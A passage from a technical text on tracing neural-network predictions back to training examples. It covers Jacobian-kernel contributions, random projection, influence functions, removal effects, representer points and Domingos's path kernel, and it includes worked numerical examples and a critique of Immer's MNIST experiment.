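The N × N matrix inversion used in Gaussian process regression is unnecessary here because the weights are already known to be the residuals. For a small network, the remaining computation is trivial. But with 50,000 images, ten classes and ten million parameters, the Jacobians contain five trillion numbers and take up 20 terabytes. Khan and colleagues say that computing the Jacobians is the bottleneck that rules out large problems.

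Anyone who needs to explain only a few predictions can avoid the storage. The kernel value κ(x*, x_i) is, up to the factor 1/δ, the rate at which the output at x_i changes as the parameters move along J(x*). Automatic differentiation computes this rate with about as much computation as a few forward passes, without building J(x_i), but every new test image requires another pass over the training set.

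A model with many classes needs a different output. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Cross-entropy then takes the same form as for a yes/no label, the weight is 1 − p, and each image needs one Jacobian instead of K. However, the explanation compares the correct class with all the others together, so it can't show which of the other classes a training image favours.

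### Random projection

When P is large, the standard remedy is to compress each Jacobian with a random matrix. Let R have P rows and k columns, with independent random entries of mean zero and variance 1/k. Replacing J(x) with J(x)R leaves every inner product unchanged on average. With Gaussian entries and a true cosine near zero, the estimated cosine has a standard error of about 1/√k, which is 0.016 for k = 4,000. This is enough to tell a cosine of 0.6 from 0.5, but not always 0.51 from 0.50. This compression reduces the 20 terabytes of Jacobians in the example to 8 gigabytes.

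Park and colleagues popularised this approach for tracing predictions to training data. They start from the same tangent model, with the same offset and residuals, and project the Jacobians to k dimensions, with k between 1,000 and 20,000. To predict what happens when training examples are missing, they also insert an inverse matrix between the two projected Jacobians. Their predictions improved as k increased up to a point, then got worse. They suggest that a coarser projection acts as a regulariser.

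*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the inverse makes projection harder. The usual justification for projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that projecting to roughly log(N)/ε² dimensions preserves the distances between N vectors up to a relative error of ε. The lemma does not cover the inverse of a projected matrix. Without regularisation, the number of projected dimensions, k, has to be at least the rank of the matrix before projection, which in a large network can be as high as the number of training examples. Contributions involve no inverse, so they avoid this problem, and a larger k makes them more accurate.

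The random matrix can be too big to store. For 300 million parameters and 1,024 dimensions, it would take more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues generate its entries as needed and then discard them. *Select or Project* (2026) instead projects each component of the network separately and joins the results. *Traceprop* (2026) uses the product structure of a layer's gradient, projecting the activations and the sensitivities with two small matrices. The inner products are still correct on average. But in Hu and colleagues' guarantees for influence scores, halving the error takes about sixteen times as many dimensions with two small matrices, and four times as many with a single large one.

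Once the projection takes little compute, reading the stored results becomes the slow part. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 test examples with 233,000 training examples. An earlier method took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. They cut the total to 11 seconds by approximating each layer's projected gradient as the product of two short vectors. They have also applied the approach to a 70-billion-parameter language model with 3.8 million training examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses this method to find the training data behind a loss of safety, stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. *FlashSketch* (2026) speeds up the projection itself, by up to about 3.2 times in one attribution system, with no loss of quality.

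Sometimes the inner products of gradients can be computed without approximation. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, do this by storing activations and sensitivities instead of full gradients. For one image and a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing 2,000 numbers instead of a million. For long texts, the method has to compare every position in one text with every position in the other, so building the full gradient can take less computation. Their software estimates the computation both methods need for each layer and picks the one that needs less.

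Most of these systems store gradients of the loss, which already include the residual, so the plain inner products of these gradients correspond to contributions rather than kernel values.

### Immer's 4s and 9s

The test used the small network described earlier, with two convolutional and three linear layers, so Immer needed none of these techniques. The task was to tell 4s from 9s, which the thesis calls the hardest pair of digits in MNIST. Immer trained the network on 3,000 randomly selected images with δ = 10, and the network classified all of them correctly.

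The largest importance weights, all at most 0.2 in size, went to 4s that look like 9s and 9s that look like 4s. To explain individual predictions, Immer showed three test images, one that the network classified correctly and two that it misclassified. Next to each were eight training images with their labels and kernel values. For both errors, the image ranked first came from the wrong class and was also one of the boundary points with a large weight. Immer concluded that this combination leads to the misclassification.

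The evidence for this account is weak, but the account is plausible. A boundary 9 has a positive residual, so it pushes the output for a test image of a 4 towards "9" if the kernel value between the two images is large and positive.

Three images are a small sample of the 1,991 4s and 9s in MNIST's test set, and the thesis gives no rule for choosing them. With only one correct prediction for comparison, we can't tell how often a correctly classified digit also has a boundary point of the wrong class at the top of its list. If this is common among ambiguous digits, the presence of such a point does little to explain the errors.

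The test also has no baseline. A 4 that looks like a 9 probably has some 9s among its nearest neighbours in pixel space, so simply comparing pixels might have turned up the same training images without any Jacobians. Immer used only one similarity measure, though Hanawa and colleagues have since compared several. Park and colleagues describe looking through the top training examples as a useful sanity check, but one that is often subjective and unreliable.

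Immer also did not retrain the network without the supposedly responsible images, which would have taken little compute at this size, so the claim that these images lead to the error is untested. An experiment by Park and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and tried a version of their score without the inverse matrix. This version is the residual times the projected inner product, which is the contribution up to a constant factor. The rank correlation between its predictions and the outputs of networks retrained on random halves of the data was only 0.056, compared with 0.499 when the inverse matrix was included. The data and networks were different from Immer's, but the gap is large.

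Without the offset, a reader also cannot tell how much of each logit comes from the training images, let alone from the eight shown.

### Kernel values and contributions can rank images differently

Immer displays the training images with their kernel values, although the prediction depends on the kernel value times the weight. The following made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network misclassifies a test image of a 4 as a 9, and the test image's Jacobian has length 10. With δ = 10, the kernel value is the length of the training image's Jacobian times the cosine of the angle between the two Jacobians. All the residuals in the example are within the range that Immer found.

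| Training image | Jacobian length | Cosine | Kernel value | Residual | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 9 | 20 | 0.6 | 12.0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary 4 | 22 | 0.5 | 11.0 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 9 that looks like a 4 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 0.15 | 1.20 |
| 4 that looks like a 9 | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | −0.18 | −0.97 |

The two ordinary digits have the highest kernel values, mainly because their Jacobians are long. But their contributions are the smallest, with about a tenth of the effect of the boundary digits. The cosine ranks the digits in a third order, with the boundary 4 first, even though that image counts against the prediction. A reader who saw only the two highest kernel values would conclude that an ordinary 9 and an ordinary 4 nearly cancel out, and would miss the boundary 9 that contributes most to the error.

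In the two errors that Immer shows, the top image had both a high kernel value and a large weight, so its contribution is probably large too. Sorting by contribution could still change the order of the other images a lot. A training image with a margin of 7 has a residual of about 0.0009, less than 1/200 of the largest residual in the experiment. Unless the kernel values vary just as widely, the order will mostly follow the weights, and the same few boundary digits will top the list for many test images.

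## A point's contribution and the effect of removing it

In the made-up example above, a 9 that looks like a 4 contributes 1.20 to the logit of a misread digit. This contribution is part of the current network's output. The effect of removing the image is the difference between this logit and the logit from a network trained without it. That difference is generally not 1.20, because the second network would also have different residuals on all the other images.

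### Removing one of three points

In the earlier one-parameter model f(x) = θx, a point's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. With training points at 1 (yes), −1 (no) and 0.5 (no), the model's output at x* = 2 is 0.966, and the point at 0.5 contributes −0.560. Removing that point and refitting the model to the other two gives θ ≈ 0.675 and an output of 1.350, a rise of 0.384. Deleting the point's term without refitting would raise the output by 0.560, to 1.526.

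The rest of the 0.560 disappears because the other two points' contributions fall from 0.763 to 0.675 each. The larger θ fits both points better, so their residuals shrink from 0.382 to 0.337 in size. The table gives the same comparison for all three points.

| Point removed | Contribution at x* = 2 | Output after refitting | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (yes) | 0.763 | 0.381 | −0.585 |
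| −1 (no) | 0.763 | 0.381 | −0.585 |
| 0.5 (no) | −0.560 | 1.350 | 0.384 |

The contributions add up to the output of 0.966, but the removal effects, with their signs reversed, add up to 0.786.

If a point has a kernel value of zero with every other training point, removing it leaves the other weights unchanged, so the prediction changes by the size of the point's contribution, with the opposite sign. In the earlier regression with points A, B and C, C was such a point. It contributed −0.20, and removing it raises the prediction by 0.20. A and B resemble each other, so each partly makes up for the loss of the other. A contributed 1.00, but removing it lowers the prediction by only 0.75. B contributed 0.15, and removing it lowers the prediction by only 0.08.

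### Estimating the effect without refitting

At θ*, the gradient of the full loss is zero, so without example i it is r_i J(x_i)ᵀ. Let H be the Hessian of the regularised loss, in its Gauss-Newton form. Deleting the example also takes Λ_i J(x_i)ᵀJ(x_i) out of H. A Newton step, which goes straight to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation, then changes the parameters by

Δθ = −(H − Λ_i J(x_i)ᵀJ(x_i))⁻¹ r_i J(x_i)ᵀ

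The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after a change of this simple form, so there is no need to invert a new matrix for each example. Applying it and multiplying by J(x*) gives

change in f(x*) ≈ −c_i r_i/(1 − Λ_i v_i)

where c_i = J(x*)H⁻¹J(x_i)ᵀ and v_i = J(x_i)H⁻¹J(x_i)ᵀ. Under the Laplace approximation, H⁻¹ is the posterior covariance of the parameters. So c_i is the posterior covariance between the outputs at x* and x_i, and v_i is the posterior variance of the output at x_i.

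In the three-point model, H is 1 + 0.236 + 0.236 + 0.062 = 1.534, where the 1 comes from weight decay and the other terms from the three points. For the point at 0.5, this gives c = 0.652, v = 0.163 and an estimated change of 0.365/0.960 = 0.381. The true change is 0.384. The estimate is slightly off because the curvatures Λ_i change as θ moves. The formula is exact for squared error and a model that is linear in its parameters, because the curvatures are then constant.

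### Two kinds of similarity

A contribution is the residual times κ(x*, x_i), the prior covariance between the outputs at x* and x_i. The removal formula uses the same residual but replaces the prior covariance with c_i/(1 − Λ_i v_i), the covariance between these outputs after conditioning the Gaussian process on every training point except i. This covariance is smaller than the prior covariance to the extent that the other points already determine the output at x*.

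The other points can only shrink this covariance when there is one parameter, but can also reverse its sign when there are more. Suppose a Gaussian process has two training points, D and E, both with label 1. The kernel value is 1 between each point and itself and 0.6 between D and E, and the noise variance is 0.1. A new input x* has kernel value 0.3 with D and 0.9 with E. Both weights are 0.588, so D contributes 0.176, E contributes 0.529 and the prediction is 0.706. If we remove D, the weight of E rises to 0.909 and the prediction rises to 0.818.

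So D contributes positively to the sum, yet removing it would raise the prediction. With D present, part of the fit to E's label comes from D, which x* resembles much less than it resembles E. Given E, the covariance between the outputs at x* and D is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.6/1.1 = −0.191. D is the point to delete if the goal is to raise the prediction, but the list of contributions doesn't show this.

A point's contribution is proportional to the change in output when a single gradient step at θ* leaves that point out, before the residuals at the other points change. This follows from work by Nickl and colleagues, who match their measure of an example's effect to the training algorithm. For Newton's method, the measure is H⁻¹ times the example's gradient, and for stochastic gradient descent it is the gradient alone. Multiplying the gradient by J(x*) gives the contribution times δ, apart from the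 sign. In the three-point model, if we delete the point at 0.5 and continue with small gradient steps from θ*, the output at x* = 2 starts to rise at 0.560 per unit of training time. The rise slows as the other two residuals shrink, and stops at a total of 0.384.

### Influence functions

R. Dennis Cook studied the effect of deleting one observation from a linear regression in 1977, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the idea to machine learning in 2017. Their influence function lowers an example's weight in the loss by a small amount ε and measures how fast the fitted model changes. At ε = 0, the output at x* changes at the rate −c_i r_i. Full removal corresponds to ε = 1, so linear extrapolation estimates its effect as −c_i r_i, without the denominator.

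The denominator matters because the model changes faster as the example loses weight. In an appendix, Nickl and colleagues derive the change throughout this process for linear regression. In the notation used here, the change at ε is −εc_i r_i/(1 − εΛ_i v_i), and the true removal effect is the average rate of change between ε = 0 and ε = 1. In the three-point model, the straight-line estimate for the point at 0.5 is 0.365, about 4% below the value with the denominator. For the point at 1, the estimate is −0.498, compared with −0.588 with the denominator.

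The influence function can be very inaccurate for isolated points. The memorised mislabelled image from earlier had a residual of 0.02 under squared error with noise variance 1, and removing it changed the prediction for that image by 1.98. With the image in the training set, the posterior variance of its output is 0.99, so the influence function estimates a change of 0.02, a hundredth of the true value. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 0.99 corrects it. Removal estimates are often most needed for images that a network has memorised, so the denominator is worth including.

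Many papers apply the method to the loss on a test example instead of the output. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) gives the formula, which multiplies the change in output by the slope of the test example's loss. The sign of the result therefore depends on the test label. A training image that pushes the prediction for a 4 towards "9" raises the loss if the test image is labelled "4" and lowers it if the test image is mislabelled "9". The output is the simpler choice for explaining what the network computed because it needs no test label.

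Koh and Liang's derivation also assumes a strictly convex loss, which makes H invertible. This assumption can fail for neural networks, so Koh and Liang add a multiple of the identity matrix to H. The Gauss-Newton matrix with weight decay doesn't need this correction.

Estimating removal effects is harder than computing contributions, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. The usual approach avoids building H and solves for H⁻¹J(x*)ᵀ by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only needs to multiply H by vectors. The solution for a given x* can be reused for every training example. Immer's network has 4,587 parameters, so H has about 21 million entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it directly. Immer could have listed estimated removal effects next to the kernel values with little extra computation.

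### Prediction error times prediction variance

Nickl and colleagues focus on how much removing an example changes the prediction for that same example. Setting x* = x_i turns c_i into v_i, and the influence function becomes −v_i r_i. An example is therefore influential only when the model both fits it badly and is uncertain about it. An ambiguous digit with a hundred similar neighbours has a large residual but little influence, because the neighbours constrain the output and keep its variance small.

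Nickl and colleagues start their derivation from Bayes' rule instead of the gradient. A posterior is proportional to the prior times one likelihood factor for each example, so we can remove an example by dividing out its factor. If all the factors are Gaussian in the parameters, the division becomes a subtraction. In linear regression with noise variance 1 and feature vector φ_i, removing the example subtracts φ_iφ_iᵀ from H and φ_i y_i from Hθ*. Solving the two resulting equations for the new parameters gives the exact removal formula without Sherman–Morrison. For a neural network, the factors are not Gaussian, so Nickl and colleagues replace them with Gaussian approximations. With a Laplace posterior and a small change in an example's weight, this recovers the influence function.

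On three image datasets, they compared the estimates with the effects of actually removing training examples. Each time, they deleted one randomly chosen example, continued training from θ* with a lower learning rate, and measured how much the class probabilities for the deleted example changed.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Examples removed, one at a time | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
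|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 546,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Convolutional (LeNet5) | 62,000 | 1,000 | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Convolutional | 895,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 76.7% |

The estimates correlated well with the true changes and roughly kept the order of the examples. This is encouraging because the networks are far larger than Immer's and the estimates used only a rough version of H, which approximates each layer's part as a product of two smaller matrices. However, the evidence consists of scatter plots without a correlation coefficient, and the CIFAR-10 plot has just 100 points.

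The experiment is also an easier test of the method than explaining a prediction would be. The effect of removing an example on its own prediction depends on v_i, which is never negative, so the prediction always moves away from the example's label. The effect on a new image depends on c_i, which can have either sign and is often a small difference between larger numbers. An estimate can therefore get v_i right and still misjudge which training images matter for a particular test image.

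In all three datasets, removing most examples had almost no effect, and a small fraction of examples accounted for most of the large effects. The influential images included some that looked mislabelled or ambiguous, while the images with little effect looked like ordinary members of their class. Nickl and colleagues also tracked the estimates during training on Fashion-MNIST and found that sensitivity became increasingly concentrated on a small part of the data. This concentration supports showing a short list of training images, at least for explaining a network's sensitivity to deletions.

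The same estimates can be used to predict how well the network does on new data. Nickl and colleagues estimated the loss on each training example if it were removed, then added up these losses to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation without retraining. They repeated this for 96 strengths of weight decay on MNIST, 96 on Fashion-MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10, and the resulting curves almost perfectly matched the loss on test data. This gives a second way to choose δ, besides the marginal likelihood that Immer used. The match is weaker evidence that individual estimates are accurate, because their errors can cancel in the total.

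### How the remaining weights readjust

Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, estimate the effect of removing training points through the importance weights instead of the parameters. They linearize the network around its starting parameters θ′ and train with a penalty on the distance from θ′ rather than from zero. The offset is then the untrained network's output, and the sum over training points is the change that training makes to it.

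Suppose we remove some points and refit this tangent model. Both the old and the new parameters are then weighted sums of the training points' Jacobians, plus θ′. Subtracting one from the other shows what happens to each weight:

- The weight of a removed point goes to zero.
- The weight of a remaining point changes from its old residual to its new one, up to a scale factor.

In the three-point model, removing the point at 0.5 changes its weight from −0.560 to zero, an increase of 0.560. The weights at 1 and −1 change by −0.044 and +0.044. The kernel values between x* = 2 and the points at 0.5, 1 and −1 are 1, 2 and −2 respectively, so the output changes by 0.560 − 0.088 − 0.088 = 0.384. The removed point's contribution accounts for the 0.560 but not for the −0.176 caused by the changes in the other two weights.

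The new residuals depend on the refitted model, so Sun and Valaee estimate them with one Newton step. This step requires solving a linear system with one unknown for each output of each remaining point, however many parameters the network has. In one test, they trained a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 2,000 MNIST images. For this network, the usual influence function requires solving a system with about 2.9 million unknowns, one for each parameter. The dual version has 18,000 unknowns if we remove 10% of the images and 2,000 if we remove 90%.

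They timed both versions on this network and on a convolutional network trained on 2,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars, removing between 10% and 90% of the data. The dual version was generally faster, whether they ran it once from a cold start or repeatedly. Both versions' parameters came about equally close to those of a retrained model. The comparison assumes that the table of kernel values is already in memory. That table has 400 million entries for the MNIST network and would have 360 billion for all 60,000 MNIST training images, so the method suits large networks with small datasets. Immer's 3,000 images and single output need only nine million.

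Sun and Valaee average the loss over the examples and keep the weight-decay factor fixed, so removing data also lowers δ. In the three-point model, removing the point at 0.5 would lower δ from 1 to 2/3 and raise the output by 0.793, compared with 0.384 if δ stayed at 1. The difference is negligible when one image out of 3,000 is removed. If half the data is removed, however, an estimate that holds δ fixed would disagree with a retrained network for a reason unrelated to linearisation.

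### When the features change too

All these formulas keep the Jacobians fixed, but a real network trained without an example would also learn somewhat different features. For example, if we remove x = 2 from the two-parameter network with training points at x = 1 and x = 2 and retrain from θ*, both parameters fall from 1 to 0.775 and the output at x* = 3 falls from 3 to 1.8. The table compares this drop of 1.2 with the quantities we can compute without retraining.

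| Quantity for the training point x = 2 | Value at x* = 3 |
|---|---|
| Contribution | 4.80 |
| Contribution divided by the number of layers | 2.40 |
| Drop estimated by the influence function | 0.23 |
| Drop estimated with the denominator | 0.96 |
| Actual drop after retraining | 1.20 |

The estimate of 0.96 is exact for the tangent model. The network's output drops further because the kernel shrinks from 4xx' to 2.4xx' as the parameters decrease, which weakens the remaining point's effect on x*. Removing one of two training points is an extreme change. When one image is removed from thousands, the parameters may stay close enough to θ* for the tangent model to remain accurate, if retraining starts from θ*. Retraining from random parameters could lead to a different minimum with different features.

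Sun and Valaee's method has the stronger requirement that the tangent at the starting parameters stay accurate throughout training. To see when this holds, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units alongside its linearisation, using 5,000 images of 3s and 5,000 images of 8s, for 4,000 passes through the data. With a stronger penalty on moving away from the starting weights, the network followed its linearisation more closely in both parameters and predictions, and its gradient approached zero faster. The influence estimates also matched a retrained network better when they removed data from both classes. With a weak penalty, both the usual and the dual versions of the estimates were unreliable.

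Test accuracy fell steadily as the penalty grew. A network that barely moves from its starting weights has mostly random features, so we can predict how it responds to a deletion, but it hasn't learned much about digits. Taking the tangent at the trained parameters, as Immer does, avoids part of this trade-off, because the tangent then only has to be accurate over the distance between two trained networks. The experiment with 3s and 8s doesn't test its accuracy over that distance. The retraining experiments of Nickl and colleagues come closer to doing so, since they start from θ*.

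This problem does not occur for infinitely wide networks with a fixed kernel. Sun and Valaee removed half the training data from two such networks, one for MNIST digits and one for aeroplanes and cars, and accurately estimated how the predictions for ten test images would change. This suggests that the method fails on ordinary networks mainly because the kernel changes, not because the method uses a single Newton step.

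Even true retraining gives a noisy estimate of the effect of removing a point. Two runs on the same data can produce different predictions if they differ in their starting parameters or the order of the examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this variation makes it hard to isolate the effect of one deletion, and that estimating the effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trained models. Nickl and colleagues avoid much of the noise by starting from θ*, but they measure how one particular network would adapt, not how the training procedure would behave on average. A contribution has no such noise for a given network, because it doesn't involve a second network.

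### Removing several points at once

Contributions add up over a group of training points, by construction. Removal effects do not, as the three-point model shows again.

| Points removed together | Sum of contributions | Sum of the separate removal effects | Actual change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 1.526 | −1.170 | −1.437 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.203 | −0.201 | −0.164 |
| All three | 0.966 | −0.786 | −0.966 |

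The points at 1 and −1 both push θ up. If we remove only one, the other's residual grows and offsets part of the change. Removing both prevents this, so the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. The points at 1 and 0.5 push θ in opposite directions, and their joint effect is smaller than the sum. Removing all three points takes θ to zero, so the change is exactly minus the total of their contributions. The same holds for any group whose kernel values with the rest of the data are all zero, as long as the features stay fixed.

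A point's contribution can differ greatly from the effect of removing it when the training set contains duplicates. In the earlier Gaussian process example, ten identical copies of one training point gave a prediction of 1.90, so each copy contributed 0.19. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by only 0.01, because the other nine carry almost the same information, but removing all ten lowers it to zero. The contributions therefore explain the prediction much better than the separate removal effects, which make each copy seem unimportant.

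Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the influence of a coherent group, meaning a group of related examples, is often larger than the sum of its members' influences. Basu and colleagues trace the discrepancy to terms that involve pairs of examples. In the notation used here, and with the weight decay held fixed, expanding the Newton step for a group gives

change in f(x*) ≈ −Σ_i c_i r_i − Σ_i Σ_j c_j Λ_j c_ij r_i

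where i and j run over the group and c_ij is the posterior covariance between the outputs at x_i and x_j. The single sum is the ordinary influence function. In the double sum, removing example i shifts the output at x_j, and because example j is gone too, its curvature Λ_j no longer resists that shift. For the points at 1 and −1, the single sum is −0.995 and the double sum adds −0.306, which gives −1.301. The full Newton step, with both points taken out of H before inverting it, gives −1.438, almost exactly the true change.

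The pairwise terms help most when the group is large or made up of similar points. Basu and colleagues tested them on logistic regression, which is linear in its parameters, with groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data. On MNIST with half the images removed, the pairwise terms raised the correlation with the true effects of removal by more than 55%. For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every group size, because such images push the parameters in similar directions and even a small group can move them far.

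These terms did not make the estimates accurate for a neural network. On a small network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, both versions underestimated the group effects, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. Nickl and colleagues found much better agreement for groups of 16 images in a task of telling 3s from 5s, and for groups of 64 on MNIST. In the first task, adding up the separate estimates was about as accurate as including the covariances within the group. Their MNIST groups were only about 0.1% of the training data, less than a tenth of the smallest share that Basu and colleagues removed, which probably explains much of the difference. The two experiments also used different networks and approximations to H.

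Nickl and colleagues also removed whole classes from Fashion-MNIST. Their estimated loss on the removed class correlated well, across classes, with the test loss of a network retrained without it. Shirts and pullovers ranked as the most sensitive classes, and bags and trousers as the least. The estimate replaces the summed gradient of a whole class with the gradient of a single image, so it is better for ranking classes than for predicting how the network's output on a given test image would change.

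The 20 training images with the largest individual effects are therefore not necessarily the best 20 to delete to correct a misread 4. Several may be near-duplicates that compensate for one another when only one is removed, or the best set may include images that seem harmless on their own. Basu and colleagues choose the group by solving an optimisation problem that includes the pairwise terms. With logistic regression on synthetic data, this method found groups with a larger estimated effect than groups of the top-ranked individual points, especially when the groups were large. They scored the groups with the same second-order estimate that the search maximises, so retraining without the chosen groups would be a stronger test.

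## Other ways to divide a prediction among training examples

Immer's sum, which uses residuals and Jacobian similarities, is one of several ways to divide a network's output among training examples. Other methods compare images only in the last layer, follow all of training instead of using its final state, or use labels in place of residuals. Some replace the network with a model that is easier to divide. These methods can rank the same training images differently, even when their terms add up to the same total.

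### The last layer alone

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, so the output is f(x) = w·h(x), where h(x) lists the activations of the last hidden layer and w the weights that multiply them. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, derived a sum from this layer only. If w has weight decay δ and the gradient with respect to w is zero, the derivation from the stationary point works as before, with h(x_i) in place of the full Jacobian, and gives

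f(x*) = Σ_i r_i h(x*)·h(x_i)/δ

The importance weight is still the residual, and the kernel compares final activations. There is no offset because the output is linear in w. The earlier layers can have any form and need no weight decay. The method also stores far fewer numbers because it keeps only each training image's final activations.

The last layer's kernel is one part of the full Jacobian kernel, which adds up similar terms for every layer. In a ReLU network without biases, the output is proportional to the weights of each layer separately. At a stationary point with the same weight decay everywhere, each layer's part of the full sum therefore equals the whole output. A five-layer network of this kind has five exact decompositions, so the full sum is five times the output. In the two-parameter network, both layers' decompositions split the output of 3 into 0.6 and 2.4. In larger networks,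 different layers' decompositions can attribute the output to different training images.

The last layer gives a coarser comparison than the full Jacobian. If the final activations come from a ReLU, they are never negative, so the kernel values aren't either. Every training 9 then pushes the prediction toward "9" for every test image, and every training 4 pushes it away. With several classes, the last layer also gives each pair of images a single kernel value shared by all classes, instead of a table with a value for each pair of classes. A training image's contributions to the ten logits are therefore proportional to its ten residuals for every test image.

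### Retraining the last layer

Many networks never reach a stationary point or were trained without weight decay. For these, Yeh and colleagues freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one with weight decay, using the original network's predicted probabilities as targets. Retraining the last layer is a convex problem, so a standard optimiser can solve it precisely. For a large convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the probabilities computed from the sum correlated almost perfectly with the original network's.

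But retraining changes what the weights mean. The residual is now the original network's probability minus the retrained network's. If the original network gives a training image a 0.98 probability of being a 9 and the retrained network gives it 0.95, the residual is 0.03, whether the label is 4 or 9. A training 4 that the network misclassifies as a 9 therefore typically supports "9". The labels no longer appear in the weights, though they still affect the result through the original network.

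On CIFAR-10, the method took about 7 seconds for retraining and then 0.1 seconds to score all the training images for one test image. Influence functions took 267 seconds to do the same scoring. Yeh and colleagues also used the method to investigate why their network misclassified 12 of 181 test images of antelopes as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most against "antelope". These four images contained antelopes but were labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues suggest that such labels teach the network to suppress "antelope" when a larger animal is present.

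This is plausible, since the antelopes are visible in all four photographs, but the repetition could have another cause. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found that the method often gives the same ranking for every test image in a predicted class. For four CIFAR-10 test images, it ranked the same three training images highest, in the same order. In a trained network, images of one class tend to have similar final activations, so the ranking depends mostly on r_i h(x_i), which does not involve the test image. The four antelope photographs may also rank high for antelopes that the network classifies correctly, in which case they do little to explain the errors.

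Sui and colleagues also found that the ranking depends on the strength of the weight decay used in retraining. When they tried four strengths between 0.00001 and 0.1 for one test image, three different training images ranked first. Someone using the method has to choose the strength and can't determine the right value from the original network.

### A correction without retraining

Sui and colleagues avoid retraining by moving the last layer's weights slightly uphill on the training loss, from w to a nearby point w°. A Newton step from w° leads approximately back to w. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss at w°, and the residuals are those at w°, then

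f(x*) ≈ Σ_i [w°·h(x*)/N + r_i h(x*)ᵀH⁻¹h(x_i)]

The first term divides the output at w° equally among the N training examples. The second term is specific to each example and equals the influence function's estimate for the last layer with its sign reversed.

The three-point model without weight decay shows how this works. Its output at x* = 2 is about 3.15, but the contributions from the earlier formula cancelled out there. Suppose we move its parameter from 1.573 to 1.5.

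| Training point | Equal share | Individual term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (yes) | 1.000 | 1.034 | 2.034 |
| −1 (no) | 1.000 | 1.034 | 2.034 |
| 0.5 (no) | 1.000 | −1.925 | −0.925 |

The totals add up to 3.143, which is very close to the output. But most of that comes from the equal shares, which carry no information about individual examples and can change their ranking. Ignoring signs, the point at 0.5 has the largest individual term but the smallest total. Reporting only the individual terms would be more informative, although they would no longer add up to the output.

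Sui and colleagues write each total as a weight times h(x*)·h(x_i). This is only a formal rearrangement, because it divides by the vector h(x_i) and moves H⁻¹ out from between the two sets of activations. The similarity that affects the ranking is h(x*)ᵀH⁻¹h(x_i). In their checks, the corrected method gave different explanations for test images of the same class. The top three training images for one test image also stayed the same when the size of the uphill step changed twentyfold. The corrected method takes more computation than the original formula because of H⁻¹, but H covers only the last layer.

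### Following the whole course of training

All the sums so far use residuals from the end of training, when easy examples have almost none left. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, instead adds up what each example did throughout training. If the training steps are infinitely small and there is no weight decay, the output at x* changes at the rate Σ_i r_i(t)K_t(x*, x_i), where K_t is the neural tangent kernel at time t. Adding up these changes from the start of training to time T gives

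f_T(x*) = f_0(x*) + Σ_i ∫ r_i(t)K_t(x*, x_i) dt

This formula doesn't need a stationary point, so it also covers networks that fit every label exactly. Suppose we train f(x) = θx with squared error, starting from θ = 0, on x = 1 with label 1 and x = 2 with label 2. Training ends at θ = 1 with both residuals at zero, so we can't use the final residuals to divide up the output. At x* = 3, the path sum assigns 0.6 to the first point and 2.4 to the second, which add up to the output of 3.

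When the residuals do not go to zero, the terms of the path sum keep growing in size after the model has stopped changing. In the three-point model with δ = 1, the output at x* = 2 settles at 0.966. Each further unit of training time then adds 0.763, 0.763 and −0.560 to the three points' terms, while weight decay subtracts 0.966. The sizes of the terms therefore depend on how long training ran, but their proportions gradually approach those of the contributions at the stationary point.

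### Whether networks are kernel machines

The title of Domingos's paper makes a stronger claim than the formula does. A kernel machine's prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of kernel values, where the weights do not depend on the test input. *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, a 2022 discussion of the theorem, notes that such a model is interpretable because the closest training samples are responsible for its response.

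To get this form, Domingos uses the integral of K_t over training as the kernel and calls it the path kernel. The weight is then the average residual over training, with more emphasis on times when K_t was large. But K_t depends on the test input, so the weight does too. For example, suppose training image A has a residual of 0.5 in the first half of training and 0.1 in the second. Its similarity to test image U is 4 and then 1, and its similarity to test image V is 1 and then 4. If each half lasts one unit of time, the path kernel is 5 in both cases, but A contributes 2.1 to U and 0.9 to V. Its weight is therefore 0.42 for U and 0.18 for V.

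Domingos acknowledges this difference in a remark, and argues that the weights still play a similar role to those in a support vector machine. He also concludes that deep learning does not really discover new representations, since it only selects from the gradients of a function fixed in advance. This seems too strong, because the path kernel depends on the route training took, and therefore on the labels. In the materials study described earlier, regression had several times as much error with the kernel from before training as with the trained kernel.

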